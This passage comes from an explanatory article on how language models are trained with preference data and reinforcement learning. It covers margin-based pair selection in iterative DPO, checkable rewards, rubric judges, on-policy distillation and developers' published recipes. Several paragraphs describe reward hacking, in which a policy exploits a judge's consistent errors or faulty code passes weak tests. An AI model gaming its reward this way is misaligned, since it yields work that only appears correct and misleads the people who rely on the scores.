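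Choosing the pair with the smallest margin consistently worked better than choosing at random, and choosing the one with the largest margin worked worst. The policy ranked only 54–55% of the small-margin pairs correctly, compared with 61–63% of the large-margin ones, so it had more to learn from labels on the small-margin pairs. Adding the 5,000 pairs with the largest margins to the other 15,000 even lowered the win rate.

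Yang and colleagues then ran three rounds with 10,000 prompts each, labelling only the half with the smallest margins. The policy improved in every round. With random selection, it improved for a round or two and then got worse. A single round on all 30,000 prompts did worse than the three selective rounds, despite using about twice as many labels. This supports spreading labels over several rounds, but the single round also included the large-margin pairs, which had done harm in the earlier test.

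They also varied how the 30,000 prompts were divided between rounds.

| Prompts in each round | Win rate judged by the gold model | Win rate judged by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000, then 10,000, then 15,000 | 19.1% | 12.1% |
| 10,000 in every round | 19.6% | 13.1% |
| 15,000, then 10,000, then 5,000 | 19.4% | 13.5% |

Saving most of the budget for the last round gave the worst results with both judges. Yang and colleagues suggest that a better early policy produces better data for later rounds. The difference between equal and shrinking batches is too small to matter, and which one scores higher depends on the judge.

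Iterative DPO with a frozen reward model normally does the opposite and picks the pair with the widest gap. Both choices can make sense, depending on where the label comes from. If the reward model supplies both the gap and the label, a wide gap makes the label more likely to be right. But an independent labeller's verdict on a wide-gap pair often just confirms what the policy already ranks correctly.

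Small margins can also be a problem, because they can mean that two responses are equally good. Asghari and colleagues' exploration method avoids many such pairs by instead selecting those on which its small networks disagree. People may also find close pairs slower and harder to judge, but Yang and colleagues assumed that every label cost the same and contained no mistakes.

### Tasks that a program can check

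In mathematics and code, a program can often replace the reward model by checking the final answer or running the code against tests, so nobody has to compare responses. The checker also doesn't become outdated as the policy changes, because it wasn't trained on an earlier policy's responses. It can still make mistakes, for example by accepting faulty code that passes weak tests.

However, the problems do become outdated. GRPO and similar algorithms learn only from differences in reward between responses to the same problem, so a group that is all right or all wrong gives no training signal about correctness. With 16 responses per problem, a policy that solves a problem 1% of the time gets all of them wrong in 85% of groups. At a 50% success rate, this almost never happens. At 95%, 44% of groups are entirely correct.

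For its 2025 model Kimi K2, the Chinese company Moonshot AI therefore kept only problems of moderate difficulty, which it judged by how often the SFT model solved them. These problems get easier for the model as it trains, so developers may still have to find new ones even if they no longer need new labels.

Checking also takes a lot of computing infrastructure. Moonshot's system could run more than 10,000 isolated test environments at once for Kimi K2. The Chinese company Kuaishou used tens of thousands for the coding model in *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026).

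Kimi's announcement of K2 cites writing a research report as a typical task that a program can't check. Developers can break "is this a good report?" into a rubric, a list of specific criteria, but a person or a model still has to decide whether the report meets them. If a model decides, it can make consistent errors, and a policy can learn to exploit them as it would those of any other reward model. Open-ended tasks therefore still need a learned judge, even if it writes out its judgements instead of giving a single score.

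### What developers report

*Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, uses reinforcement learning on fresh responses instead of DPO, so the reward model scores what the policy itself writes. The developers used an existing open reward model with 8 billion parameters and collected no new human labels for it. They took prompts from Anthropic's dialogue data but didn't train on its preference labels. A length penalty corrects for a known bias toward long responses. They also tracked a reward-model score on separate prompts every five steps, which can reveal overfitting to the training prompts but not to the reward model's errors.

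Several other recent recipes train specialists first and then merge them. Kuaishou used supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to train five specialists, for areas such as software engineering and web search. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a similar approach, and Moonshot's 2026 model Kimi K3 has nine specialists for different combinations of subject and reasoning effort. All three merge the specialists by *on-policy distillation*, in which the merged model writes responses and training moves its probabilities for each next token toward those of the specialists.

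This distillation uses fresh responses and frozen teachers, but it carries less risk of overoptimisation than training against a frozen reward model. In its usual form, it minimises the KL divergence from the teacher, which is zero when the models match. Training therefore has a natural stopping point, whereas a policy trained against a reward model can often keep finding responses with a higher reward. The merged model can still inherit errors that the specialists learned from their own rewards.

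DeepSeek dropped conventional reward models for tasks that are hard to check. The policy itself acts as the judge, using rubrics, and reinforcement learning trains it to judge as well as to write, so the judge changes along with the policy. *DeepSeek-V4* describes the resulting scores as highly robust and says the approach needs few human annotations, but it reports no measured comparison with a frozen judge. As in self-rewarding training, the policy and judge may share blind spots.

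Moonshot tried to reduce that risk in Kimi K2 by updating the judge on tasks with known answers. The model acted as its own judge, which it learned to do from public and in-house preference data before reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, it wrote responses to open-ended prompts and compared them in pairs against rubrics, some of which were meant to prevent reward hacking. Meanwhile, Moonshot kept updating the judge with the model's new responses to checkable problems. This gives the judge independent evidence, but only on checkable tasks. Moonshot expects better judgement on these tasks to carry over to creative writing and other open-ended work. It reports broad improvements but no comparison that isolates the effect of the updates.

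An accurate judge matters all the more because of how Kimi K2's training limits movement. For each response, the loss is

$$\Big(r(x,y) - \bar r(x) - \tau \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y \mid x)}\Big)^2$$

where $\bar r(x)$ is the average reward for the prompt, $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the policy that wrote the responses and $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty. The loss is zero when the log-ratio equals $(r - \bar r)/\tau$. The penalty applies only to movement since the last samples, so small changes can add up over many iterations, as they do in iterative DPO when developers keep resetting the reference policy.

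Ai2 still trains its open models with DPO on fixed data, as a stage between supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning. For Tülu 3 (2024), GPT-4o labelled pairs that included responses from the SFT model and from other models. After one stage of DPO, reinforcement learning with automatic checks improved mathematics and instruction-following. For Olmo 3 (2025), Ai2 took the preferred responses from a 32B model and the rejected ones from a 0.6B model of the same family, so the pairs needed no labelling. It then used reinforcement learning, with automatic checks where possible and a language-model judge for chat.

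Ai2 tested its choice of DPO for Olmo 3. Further fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone made the model worse, while DPO on the pairs improved it. Pan and colleagues, by contrast, found that fine-tuning nearly matched DPO. The starting points probably explain the difference. Pan and colleagues' preferred responses were far better than their policy's, whereas Olmo 3 was already strong enough to gain little from imitating the 32B model.

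Llama 3 (2024) is the best-documented recent example of repeated human labelling. Meta ran six rounds, each with new human comparisons that included responses from the latest models. In each round, it trained the reward model on all the preference data collected so far, used that model to select responses for fine-tuning, and then ran DPO mainly on the newest comparisons. Meta also tried PPO, but found that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better. This result supports choosing DPO over PPO, but doesn't show how much the six rounds or retraining the reward model contributed.

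Even open models aren't fully documented. NVIDIA's model card for DeepSeek-V4-Pro lists the data collection and labelling methods as undisclosed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish extensive safety evaluations of their leading models but not full training recipes, so outsiders can't tell how often these companies retrain their reward models or how many human labels they still collect. Anthropic's weekly retraining dates from 2022 and may differ greatly from what the company does now.
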